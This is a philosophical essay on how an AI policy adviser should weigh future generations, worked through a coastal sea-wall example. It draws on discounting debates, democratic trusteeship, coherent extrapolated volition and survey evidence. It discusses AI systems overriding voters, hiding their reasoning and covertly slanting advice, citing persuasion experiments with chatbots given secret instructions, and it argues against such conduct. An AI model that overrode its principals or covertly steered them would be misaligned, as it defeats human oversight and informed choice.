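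This doesn't justify a programmer simply setting δ to zero. Gabriel argues that building AI around one moral doctrine would impose it on people who reasonably disagree, and that powerful systems could turn this into domination. Gabriel instead favors finding principles that people with different beliefs can regard as fair, perhaps by looking for existing agreement or by holding a vote. But Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since past societies accepted serious injustices. Both warnings apply to the Cabinet's adviser. A δ of zero and a δ of 3% both embody contested moral views, and leaving the number to the software's defaults only hides the choice.

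### Would equal weight demand too much?

Suppose one generation can make a sacrifice that yields a small benefit every year forever. Without discounting, the total benefit will eventually exceed the sacrifice, however large. Arrow found equal treatment of generations reasonable as a principle, but accepted some discounting because he thought equal treatment would require any one generation to save far too much.

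In Ramsey's model, a nation should save until the amount it saves, multiplied by the benefit of spending one more pound now, equals the gap between its present enjoyment and the highest attainable level, which Ramsey called Bliss. On Ramsey's illustrative scale, where Bliss is 8, a family that earns £500 and spends £200 has an enjoyment of 3, so the gap is 5. Spending another pound would add about 1/60, so the family should save the other £300, because 300 × 1/60 = 5. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Ramsey considered the model's most serious omission to be the wars and earthquakes that might destroy the savings.

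The economist Partha Dasgupta made a similar calculation with two assumptions from the Stern Review: a δ of 0.1%, to allow for extinction, and the rule that a sum is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. He considered a society of constant size, without new inventions, that lives off capital earning 4% a year. Under these assumptions, its best plan is to let consumption grow by 4 − 0.1 = 3.9% a year. Consumption can keep growing at that pace only if the capital does too, so the society must reinvest 3.9 of every 4 it earns, a saving rate of 97.5%.

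No government could ask for that. But the low δ is only part of the reason, and Dasgupta mainly criticised the assumption about wealth. If a sum is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, the same calculation gives a saving rate of about 49%, still with a δ of 0.1%, because poor early generations have a stronger claim against rich later ones. The coastal city's 300 million of damage in 2076 also counts as only about 71 million, so the wall is no longer worth building. An adviser can therefore weigh every generation equally and still advise against the wall, because it would take money from poorer people to help richer ones.

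Parfit's more direct reply to the objection is that if we believe no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice, we should limit the sacrifice, not discount the value of later lives. Suppose the city could spend its 100 million to prevent either 100 million of damage in 2046 or 300 million in 2096, to people who are equally well off. Both choices cost today's taxpayers the same, yet a discount rate of 3% would favour preventing the smaller disaster. The wall's cost of 200 per taxpayer, spread over ten years, is also not an excessive sacrifice on any ordinary view.

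 Any limit on sacrifice will be somewhat arbitrary. A discount rate chosen to keep sacrifices small has the same fault and hides it better.

### Special obligations to contemporaries

Parfit accepts that a government may give its own citizens some priority, but denies that this justifies an ordinary discount rate. We may care more about our children than our grandchildren, but hardly more about the fifteenth generation than the sixteenth. The discount should therefore level off, whereas a fixed yearly rate keeps reducing the weight given to later generations indefinitely.

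Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, thinks weakening bonds can justify some pure time preference, and that Parfit's exception for grave harms doesn't refute the idea. But these bonds connect us to only some of the people who will ever live, and Mogensen holds that among people with no significant ties to us, those who live later can't matter less for that reason. In the coastal city, a discount for weakening kinship might apply to residents' great-grandchildren, but it would give families who move there from abroad the same weight whether they arrive in 2076 or 2176.

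A discount that levels off also makes an adviser's plans inconsistent over time, as Ramsey saw. An adviser in 2026 might weigh the people of 2076 and 2126 almost equally and plan a fund for both. By 2076 the first group will be the present generation, and an adviser using the same rule will favour them and recommend spending the second group's share.

Sidgwick explained special ties differently. He argued that people usually do more good by looking after those whose needs they know, so a utilitarian can approve of family loyalty without thinking that one person's happiness matters more than another's. This argument justifies partiality in a parent better than in a cabinet. Schmidt and Barrett note that we expect legislators not to favour their friends and relatives when making law, but leave open how far a state may favour its own nationals.

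### The non-identity problem

Large policies change who is born. A sea wall affects taxes, jobs and house prices, and so influences who moves to the city, who meets whom and when they have children. Someone who is 20 when a flood hits the city in 2076 will be born in 2056. If the city had built the wall, that person would probably never have existed, and someone else would have been born instead. If the victim's life is worth living despite the flood, it is hard to say that the decision not to build the wall made them worse off. This is the non-identity problem, and it threatens the idea that we can wrong future people at all.

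Sidgwick's argument holds even if a policy changes who is born, because a utilitarian compares the happiness in two possible futures and does not need the same people in both. A future in which a city's 20-year-olds lose their homes is worse than one in which different 20-year-olds keep theirs.

People who think justice is owed to particular persons need another answer. Schmidt and Barrett report that many political philosophers think we owe it to future people not to bring them into existence with lives below a decent minimum, or in conditions that violate their rights. This duty would cover deadly floods but perhaps not a modest loss of comfort. Others think we can owe duties to whoever fits a description, such as "the residents of the lower city in 2076". Similarly, a builder owes safe stairs to a school's future pupils without knowing who will enrol.

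These answers don't explain what would be wrong with having no future people, since nobody would exist to suffer the injustice. Sidgwick's theory does, but it has the drawback of requiring us to maximise the number of people multiplied by their average happiness. A city of 1.2 million people at a happiness level of 6 would be better than a city of 1 million at 7. An adviser doesn't have to accept that it should make the population larger in order to give equal weight to everyone who will live.

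### Recommending the wall and overriding the voters

Suppose the adviser weighs all generations equally, makes the milder assumption about wealth and finds the wall worth building, but 60% of voters oppose it. The adviser should recommend the wall and tell ministers that most voters disagree. This recommendation does not by itself imply that ministers should override those voters, a distinction Parfit also draws in his reply to the argument from democracy.

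Going further requires another premise. Schmidt and Barrett set out the usual one, that good consequences outweigh values such as legitimacy when the stakes are high enough. Choices that affect the far future have enormous stakes, the argument goes, so consequences should largely settle them. The claim about enormous stakes fails for the wall. A storm that does 300 million of damage is serious, but cities regularly face decisions of that size, and voters would decide very little if each one justified setting aside a vote.

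The argument has more force where human survival is at stake, but even there impartiality also gives reasons not to override voters. A system with the power to overrule them would use it many times and would sometimes be wrong about the facts or about what matters. People in 2076 will need to be able to correct such errors, and their interest in inheriting that ability counts as much as their interest in dry streets. A utilitarian who sets δ at zero may therefore conclude that deferring to voters does more good over time, even when a particular vote is mistaken. Someone else may also set δ at zero but hold that voters have a right to decide regardless of the consequences.

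Anyone defending overriding would have to show that the system is reliable, that the stakes justify overriding, and that people could still undo the system's mistakes. The equal importance of generations is not evidence for any of these claims.

Longtermists' own proposals are mostly advisory. John's *Representing future generations* recommends government research institutes, assessments of each policy's effects on posterity, and citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, to speak for future generations. The assessments would have no end date and would not discount effects merely for coming later. John would like courts or public sanctions to enforce them, which goes somewhat beyond advice. The assemblies would only make recommendations, which a cabinet could reject, though it would risk losing public approval if it kept ignoring them.

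## Middle positions that protect future choice or show several horizons

In *Representing future generations: political presentism and democratic trusteeship*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010) argues that present citizens may govern more or less as they like, as long as later citizens keep the power to govern themselves. He calls this view democratic trusteeship because the living act as trustees of the democratic process, not of everything that might be good for later people.

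### Trustees of the democratic process

Thompson's best argument starts from our ignorance. We can't be sure that people in two hundred years will want national parks or need renewable fuels. Thompson argues that the less we know about what later citizens will need, the more they will need a working way to decide it for themselves. Economists and politicians often draw nearly the opposite conclusion, treating such doubts as a reason to give distant people little weight. Thompson's principle also avoids the non-identity problem, because it does not depend on which particular people come to exist.

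Thompson describes two versions of this principle. Under the milder one, citizens should leave their successors at least as much capacity to make collective decisions as they have themselves. Thompson adapts this version from the philosopher John Locke, who held that people may take land if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Under the more demanding version, each generation should give later ones as much control as it can without losing control over its own decisions. Thompson doesn't choose between them, but warns that the second may be too demanding.

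An adviser following either version would look for decisions that are hard to reverse. If the city borrowed the 100 million for the sea wall at 3% over 50 years, it would owe about 3.9 million a year until 2076, whether or not later residents still wanted the wall. The adviser would flag that loan, as well as a constitutional ban on coastal building or the permanent sale of the only strip of land where a wall could stand. It should probably also flag its own role if the city is dismissing the engineers who could check its work, since residents in 2076 might then be unable to reverse that decision. Thompson worries about this kind of institutional damage as well as environmental damage, because citizens' confidence in their form of government may be impossible to restore once lost.

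Thompson suggests that such trustees could make the government justify any measure that reduces later citizens' democratic capacity. The government would have to show that present citizens' wishes require the measure and that no less restrictive one would do at a reasonable cost. The trustees could also halt a measure while a court reviewed it. An AI adviser could draft the questions the government would have to answer, but if it could halt a measure, it would be acting for the government rather than advising it.

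The flood shows the principle's main weakness. A city that loses its lower half in 2076 can still hold elections, so a strict trustee of the democratic process would have no grounds to object to 300 million of damage. Broadening the principle to protect people's power to decide to live in the flooded area would create another problem, because almost any loss takes some choice away from somebody, and an adviser that counted them all would again have to judge which parts of later people's welfare matter. The narrow reading works better as a minimum requirement, rather like the formally "safe" policies for AI planners, and leaves most spending decisions open. It also presupposes a democracy to pass on, so it would give the UAE's Cabinet advisers little to protect.

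### Representing a nearer future

The oldest surviving Greek law on stone barred anyone who had served as *kosmos*, a leading city official, from serving again for ten years. In *The Semi-Future Democracy*, Santos Campos (2024) uses this law to ask whether democracies can take the distant future seriously without giving up strict limits on how long anyone holds power. Democracies govern for an indefinite future, but those limits are part of what makes them legitimate.

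Many proposals assume that ideas such as representation apply over any length of time. Santos Campos tests this by applying them to the past, since we are the future people of earlier ages, and asks whether medieval landlords governed us or whether a dictator who talked about the nation's future represented us. Students who all seem to agree that we have duties to future people are often divided over these questions. Santos Campos therefore proposes a "semi-future" order that limits representation to a nearer future, which the book calls a new form of presentism.

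The doubts apply to what Santos Campos calls the non-overlapping future, when nobody alive will have shared any part of their life with anyone alive today. If no one lives beyond 115, everyone alive in 2026 will have died by 2141, and everyone whose life overlapped with theirs will have died by 2256. An adviser whose horizon ended in 2256 could still represent the flood victims of 2076 and their grandchildren. By comparison, a discount rate of 3% cuts the weight of a loss in 2256 to about a thousandth of its present weight.

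But a leak of buried radioactive waste would hurt people just as much in 2400 as in 2200, and this adviser could speak only for the victims in 2200. Duties of justice might still protect the people of 2400. Santos Campos thinks no democratic theorist can accept leaving long-term problems to justice alone, but those duties seem to be the only protection these people would have.

Democracies tend to do better than other governments on long-run goals, but Santos Campos does not base the case for democracy on that, because a democracy would then lose its legitimacy whenever it got worse results than a rival. By the same reasoning, an AI system with more power than an adviser would not earn the right to decide for voters just by planning for 2076 better than they do.

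### What citizens would want on reflection

Another way to lengthen an adviser's horizon is to follow what citizens would want if they were better informed and had thought longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, proposed the best-known version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He meant it for a superintelligence with power over all of humanity, but the idea also applies to smaller systems.

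In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without really helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's deeper wish, for the diamond rather than for box A, his volition. The system Yudkowsky proposes would work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

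The position is attractive because it separates mistakes from preferences. A resident who opposes the wall because he overrates the present defences is making the same kind of mistake as someone who asks for box A, but a resident who knows the risk and still prefers to keep the 200 has not obviously made one.

The method also weighs how strong and clear people's preferences are. Yudkowsky writes that a weak and confused preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. If the 60% who oppose the wall barely care and a tenth of the city is frightened of losing its homes, that tenth could prevail. Yudkowsky would also require more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to steer them away from one, and would leave options open where people's reflective wishes can't be predicted. By the end of the same paper, Yudkowsky doubted whether some of these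 rules should be built in at the start. The system starts from the people alive when it is switched on, so those not yet born count only as far as the living would care about them on reflection.

Nobody has observed the reflection, so someone has to model it, and the result can depend on the model. If 60% of voters oppose the wall and the modeller assumes that a third of them would change their minds after learning more, opposition falls to 40% and the adviser recommends building. If the modeller assumes that only one in ten would, 54% still oppose it. A modeller who wanted the wall could easily find reasons for the first assumption, and no voter could show that it was wrong.

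More data would not entirely solve this. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that idealised versions of ourselves can supply an authoritative standard, partly because different ways of idealising a person may lead to different values, and choosing between them seems to require values already. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract puzzle about patterns on a grid. Education changes what people want as well as what they know. A resident might come to want the wall after a year with flood engineers, but not after a year with families who struggle to pay their taxes.

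Yudkowsky concedes much of this, including that the programmers choose the starting point, and writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Yudkowsky also thinks people should not believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. At least between humans, Fred's disagreement is final once he has heard the argument. Yudkowsky makes an exception for a superintelligence, and even guesses that it would harm people by arguing with them or showing its reasoning. But hiding its reasoning would be a serious problem in a government adviser, since ministers and voters can't challenge reasoning they never see.

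A city can ask people to reflect instead of simulating them. Thompson describes a citizens' assembly in British Columbia whose members were chosen more or less at random and met weekly for nine months to consider the province's electoral system. By all accounts nearly all of them mastered the technical questions, and their recommendation went to a referendum. Researchers have also run experiments in which people imagine being future citizens. An assembly is slow and its members may still be wrong, but the public can see who took part and what changed members' minds. An adviser could give the assembly flood forecasts and report its conclusions, leaving much less room for the adviser's own guesses.

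### Showing several horizons

An adviser could also work out how each option does over several time horizons and leave the choice of horizon to officials whom voters can remove.

The American political scientist Roger Pielke calls this role the honest broker. It is one of four roles he distinguishes for scientists who deal with government, along with the pure scientist, the science arbiter and the issue advocate. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke says that an issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one preferred outcome, and he thinks healthy democracies need such people. An honest broker tries to "expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" so that decision-makers can narrow it by their own values (quoted in Adler 2007, *Devaluing Science*). The UAE's Cabinet AI Adviser is closer to an issue advocate because it gives final recommendations.

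An honest broker might give the cabinet the table below on the sea wall. The wall costs 100 million and prevents 300 million of damage in 2076. The last three rows weight every generation equally and allow for a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction.

| How the adviser counts the future | Value of damage prevented (millions) | Value minus cost (millions) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore everything after 30 years | 0 | −100 | Don't build |
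| Discount at 3% a year | 68 | −32 | Don't build |
| Discount at 2% a year | 111 | +11 | Build |
| Equal weight, later residents no richer | 285 | +185 | Build |
| Equal weight, later residents twice as rich, money worth half as much to them | 143 | +43 | Build |
| Equal weight, later residents twice as rich, money worth a quarter as much to them | 71 | −29 | Don't build |

The argument for this approach is that it puts the moral choice where voters can see it. A minister who rejects the wall has to accept one of the rows that count against it, and can't blame the software. The approach would also fit the UAE's decree-law, which keeps discretionary powers with people.

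However, someone has to choose which rows to show. If an adviser showed only the first two and the last, the reader would see three different ways to count the future, all unfavourable to the wall. If it showed only the other three, all the results would favour the wall, and the numbers would be accurate in both cases. Pielke worries about similar selectivity among human experts, whose advocacy often takes a stealth form. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, he accuses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, of slipping assumptions into its analysis. Whether or not the charge is fair, an adviser could easily do this with discount rates.

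The best protection is probably to fix the set of time horizons before anyone knows which projects they will favour. Parliament, or the cabinet in a public decision, could choose them once for all large projects, and the adviser would then have to show the results for every horizon each time.

The adviser still has to choose a default, because ministers with forty items to get through will look at the first row or whichever one is in the headline. It could use a break-even rate as the headline instead. The wall is worth building if the cabinet would discount the damage at less than about 2.2% a year, because 300 ÷ 1.022⁵⁰ is roughly 100. Ministers can then see what the decision depends on without being steered towards an answer. The break-even rate still depends on the forecast of 300 million in damage, so the adviser should also show that it falls to about 0.8% if the damage is half as large.

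The options an adviser lists matter as much as the horizons it lists. An honest broker might point out that the city could reserve the land cheaply now and decide about the wall in 2040, when it will know more about the sea. That option would also appeal to Thompson, because it leaves later voters a choice.

4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* notes that honest brokers are more often organisations than people. This gives some hope for a set of 32 specialised advisers, provided ministers see the advisers' disagreements as well as the combined result. But if the cabinet always picks the 30-year row, even a perfect broker can only show that people not yet born are being neglected.

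### Does persuasive advice leave the choice free?

Showing ministers several time horizons leaves them free to choose only if they can look at the alternatives and make up their own minds. It is less certain that they can when the adviser argues better than anyone they have met.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The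 debaters, four of them world champions, picked the issues, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the canvassers by 6.9, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics. The AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. Coaching the debaters against the AI system that had beaten them narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7.

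The AI models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, the factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making false ones. This is awkward for the honest broker, whose job is to supply a lot of information. The results suggest that an adviser's briefs should be short and that someone else should check the facts.

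Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That fading is fairly reassuring for public opinion, but it matters less for a cabinet, which may sign a building contract within a week of reading the advice.

In these experiments, AI argued openly for one side with people who had agreed to a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave a chatbot they had built to 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they switched one group to a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject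 came up naturally. The other two groups kept the normal chatbot, but one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it about ten times as far. The covert argument shifted votes on a monthly payment of $1,500 by roughly 1 percentage point, which could easily be zero, while the open conversation shifted them by roughly 21. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. People who did see it barely changed their views either, perhaps because it was usually a brief remark in a conversation about something else.

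Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion is less of a threat to democracies than many fear. I hesitate to apply this to a cabinet, where the adviser doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring up the sea wall because it is already on the agenda. A smaller test in the same project is closer to this case. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either gave a balanced account or quietly favoured the positive side. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert campaign, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

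Neither team studied ministers, who have their own staff and political opponents, or an adviser instructed to set out the options evenly. They also did not test a slant hidden in the choice of discount rate, which might not feel like an argument. In the eight-week experiment, though, people with the covert version were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

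Velez and colleagues point out that a covert slant must show up in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. Auditors could test a cabinet adviser quite simply by submitting the same wall proposal several times, with the storm in 2046, 2076 and 2106, and checking that the recommendation changes only as the published horizons require.

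## What citizens want for the future

If citizens already care about people who will be alive in 2076, an adviser that serves present citizens and one that counts all generations equally will often recommend the same thing. Researchers have looked for this concern in election results, surveys, laboratory games and town meetings. Their findings differ a good deal, partly because they used different methods.

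### Disaster spending at the ballot box

The most discouraging evidence comes from American elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with the presidential vote in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties over the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending comes after a disaster and is mostly payments to people, such as farmers who have lost their crops. Preparedness spending comes beforehand and pays for things like flood protection and firefighter training.

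When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

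A mayor who builds the sea wall should therefore expect little credit from voters, but impatience may not be the reason. Impatient voters would presumably respond most to money that arrived just before the election, but these voters responded about equally to relief from the final year and relief from the previous three. They rewarded payments to individuals but not shared relief such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending is shared too, so we can't really tell from the study whether voters dislike paying early or just prefer money that goes to individuals.

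Surveys have found nearly the opposite. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short questioned 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). In the 2021 survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention improved their opinion of the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

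People can say they favour prevention in a survey without meaning it, so Gilens and colleagues tried to find out whether they did. When asked what came to mind about disaster spending, before any mention of prevention, 30% of respondents brought up prevention and 33% brought up relief. The researchers also found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects, though one more defeat would have put the rate below that average. Still, the approved measures included $400 million for dams and flood control in New Jersey.

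Both studies can be right. A family knows when it has received a relief payment, but few people hear that the government has strengthened a levee. The survey, by contrast, told respondents exactly what the governor had done. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not test this explanation. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that people may be less short-sighted about the future than about the past, and an election is largely a judgment on the past.

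An AI adviser that learned citizens' preferences from election results could easily conclude that they don't value flood protection, when in fact nobody had told them they were getting any.

### Impatience or doubt

*Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) tested why people reject policies whose benefits are far away. Respondents read about a reform to Social Security, the American public pension scheme, that would raise taxes and cut benefits slightly now to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts when the scheme ran short of money. The researchers randomly varied how far off the shortage was.

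Timing affected support, though not enormously. Support was nearly 20% higher when the shortage was five years away than when it was 40 years away (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*). Among the first 1,067 respondents, the difference was about as large as the one between people with and without a college degree (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008, *Does Timing Matter?*). Most of these respondents opposed the reform however the researchers worded the question, and support was lowest when they were asked whether they would be willing to pay for it.

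Doubt seems to have been the main reason for the gap. People who trusted the government to use money wisely were about as willing to pay for a distant benefit as for a near one, while people with little trust were much less willing to pay for the distant one. Describing the reform as a "simple matter of bookkeeping" also shrank the gap. Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that people valued benefits less simply because they came later, or because they might be dead by then.

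This evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers could assign dates at random but not trust, and trusting people may also be more patient. Many respondents also did not fully believe the dates. Those who read that the shortage was 40 years away later gave a median estimate of 20, so the study is weaker evidence about a flood in 2076 than it seems. But other work suggests the same conclusion. *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, an experiment in which people chose between policies with varying features, found only a slight preference for quicker rewards. According to *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys*, the usual survey questions mix up impatience with attitudes to risk.

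The distinction matters because impatience and doubt can produce the same vote. Imagine a resident who cares about 2076 as much as about today, but who thinks there is a 3% chance each year that the city will raid the maintenance budget and let the wall decay. She gives the wall this chance of still working when the storm comes:

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

To her, preventing 300 million of damage is then worth about 65 million, so she votes against a wall that costs 100 million. Her neighbour trusts the city completely but discounts the future at 3% a year, so he values the wall at 68 million and also votes against it.

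An adviser should respond differently to the neighbour and the resident. The neighbour has a preference, and an adviser that serves present citizens must either follow it or admit that it disagrees. The resident is forecasting a risk that her city can reduce. If a law reserved the maintenance money and halved the yearly risk to 1.5%, she would give the wall a 47% chance of working, value it at about 141 million and vote for it.

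Follow-up studies by Jacobs and Matthews support this kind of advice. Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment when the money went into a fund legally reserved for those purposes. They were also much more willing to pay fuel taxes for infrastructure when their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project. In *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, Jacobs and Matthews (2017) propose a general theory that people support public investment when they have reason to expect the government to deliver.

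Mistaking doubt for impatience would also distort an AI planner. If a programmer inferred the planner's discount factor, γ, from the resident's vote, the planner would give flood victims in 2076 less weight because the resident distrusts the city council. If the planner's forecasts already included the risk of neglect, it would count that risk twice.

### Why a few people can exhaust a shared pool

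People who would gladly make sacrifices for the future may still hold back if they expect others to undo the effort. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) studies this problem with a game. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills and passes to a new group of five, but if they take more, all later groups get nothing. After each group there is an 80% chance that another will follow, and later players cannot give anything back to earlier ones.

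A fair share is 10 units, and 68% of players took that or less, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only four had a full pool for that group, two had one for the third, and none had one for the fourth.

If four players take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is lost. When 68% of players show restraint, the chance that all five players in a random group do so is only about 15% (0.68⁵ ≈ 0.15).

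In another 20 games, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median, or middle, of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived to the end. Under this rule, three restrained players can outvote two greedy ones, which by itself would raise a random group's chance of preserving the pool to about 81%. Voting also reassured players who were willing to hold back only if others did, because they no longer risked losing out. The share proposing 10 or less rose to 88%, and at that rate the chance of preserving the pool is about 99%.

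The vote had to bind everyone to sustain the pool. In a further version, three players followed the median of their own votes while the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues ran simulations using the players' actual choices, and only 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone.

A voluntary fund for the sea wall would probably fail for the same reason, even in a generous city, while a tax on everyone might succeed. An adviser that judged residents' concern for 2076 by their donations would underestimate what they would vote for. But a binding vote protects the future only if most voters want to protect it. If 60% of the city opposes the wall, the other 40% must go without it too. Players in the game also had none of the doubt that Jacobs and Matthews found, because they knew that restraint would refill the pool.

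A later review, *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (Hauser, 2025), concludes that many people will make sacrifices for later generations and that a stubborn minority can undo those sacrifices. Hauser cites a United Nations survey of 73,000 people in which 80% wanted stronger government action on climate change, but cautions that this is easy to say. A better test is an American experiment in which people could give part of a $450 windfall to a climate charity. They gave half of it on average, and only 6% gave nothing. They also guessed that 51% of participants were willing to fight climate change, when the true figure was 62%, and learning how many others cared made them give more. A city's AI adviser could likewise publish accurate figures on how many residents would pay for the wall.

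Hauser sees two larger roles for AI, as a participant that cooperates with people and as a planner that designs rules to help them cooperate. So far, these are suggestions for research. Hauser also warns that heavy AI use takes a lot of energy, which could add to the problems that later generations inherit.

### Speaking as residents of 2060

Researchers can also ask people to speak as citizens of a later time. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba divided some residents into two groups to help plan for the years up to 2060. One group spoke for the present generation and the other for the people of 2060, as Kobayashi explains in *Future Design Research*. The method, called Future Design, asks participants to imagine that they have travelled forward in time without ageing. In Yahaba they put on the town's festival coats to mark the change. The future group's proposals included a nature park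 on a local mountain associated with the writer Kenji Miyazawa.

In a later session, the same participants discussed the water supply and proposed that the town raise its water rates, which it did, according to the Future Design Research Center. This is stronger evidence than a stated concern for the future, because the proposal meant higher bills for the participants themselves. However, they may have cared more about the water supply than their neighbours did, and it is hard to separate the effect of the role from the effect of spending hours on the subject. The University of Osaka, which helped run the exercises, reports that many participants came to hold the present and future viewpoints together.

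*Thinking from the perspective of imaginary future generations changes the public perception* (Fuchigami, Ikenaga and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial of the idea in Suita, a city of about 380,000 near Osaka. Some 286 of the city's 739 kilometres of water pipe are past their official 40-year life. In 2022 the researchers sent questionnaires to 2,000 randomly chosen households and received 696 valid replies. Respondents answered both as themselves and as imagined members of a future generation. In the future role they were more willing to accept higher water rates and a merger with neighbouring areas' water services. The effect on water rates was particularly strong among people who pictured a bleak future for the city.

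This shows that the change of viewpoint doesn't require a long meeting. But only about a third of households replied, and people who answer the same questions in two roles can probably guess what the researchers hope to see. Someone speaking for the future may also care less about a bill that arrives next month.

*The Politics of Non‐Existence* (Setälä, 2024) helps to explain what such exercises can and can't achieve. People can fail later generations by misunderstanding their interests or by knowingly neglecting them. Residents who overrate the present sea defences misunderstand the interests of people in 2076, while those who know the risk and still keep their 200 neglect them.

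Discussion is good at correcting misunderstanding, since people hear from experts and from one another. Setälä is less confident that it corrects neglect of the future. If the wall goes against the interests of most people in the room, the members may reinforce each other's bias towards the present, and nobody from 2076 is there to object. Future Design might help because it gives some participants the job of objecting, and Yahaba's water rates are modest evidence that it does. An AI adviser has much the same limits as an expert witness. It can correct a resident's beliefs about the sea, but a better forecast won't persuade someone who already accepts the forecast and doesn't care.

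### Are the young more far-sighted?

In *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, John reviews the evidence and finds no systematic link between youth and support for long-term policy, even though young people will see more of the future. Some studies of personal discount rates find that older people are less patient with money, about as many find that they are more patient, and others find no difference. Many of these studies use delays of less than a year, but the three that look at least ten years ahead also disagree with one another. In the Social Security experiment, age had no discernible effect on support for long-term investment.

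The best evidence on the other side comes from a study of 305 Swiss referendums, in which a 20-year-old was 10% more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for the environment. But most of the referendums were about issues such as schools, unemployment and care at the end of life. Young and old may vote differently on these because they need different things now, rather than because their time horizons differ. An adviser that gave extra weight to young respondents would probably not look much further ahead.

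Giving people a role may work better than selecting them by age. John cites a Japanese survey that asked parents to vote on behalf of their children, and a sizable minority chose a different party from their usual one. John's own proposal combines youth with a role and an incentive. Randomly chosen young people would sit in an advisory assembly. Thirty years later, auditors would set the members' pension bonuses according to how well their advice had served people. A pension bonus wouldn't motivate an AI adviser, but a city could try the same scheme on the officials who choose the adviser's time horizon.

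### How the question changes the answer

Suppose the coastal city polls its residents about the sea wall. If it asks whether governments should prevent floods or pay for repairs afterwards, a large majority will probably choose prevention. If it asks each taxpayer for 200 now, for a wall that will matter after 2070, most may refuse. Some of them would probably change their minds if the money went into a fund reserved for the wall, and more might after spending an afternoon playing the role of residents in 2076. An adviser could truthfully present any of these results as what citizens want.

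However, an adviser should not use all these answers in the same way. A resident who learns that the money is safe is still deciding for herself, with better information, so an adviser that serves present citizens should count her new answer. If a resident speaks for 2076, she is judging what somebody else would want. That answer is useful, but the adviser should show it separately, because adding it to the tally of present opinion would mix a trustee's judgment with citizens' own preferences.

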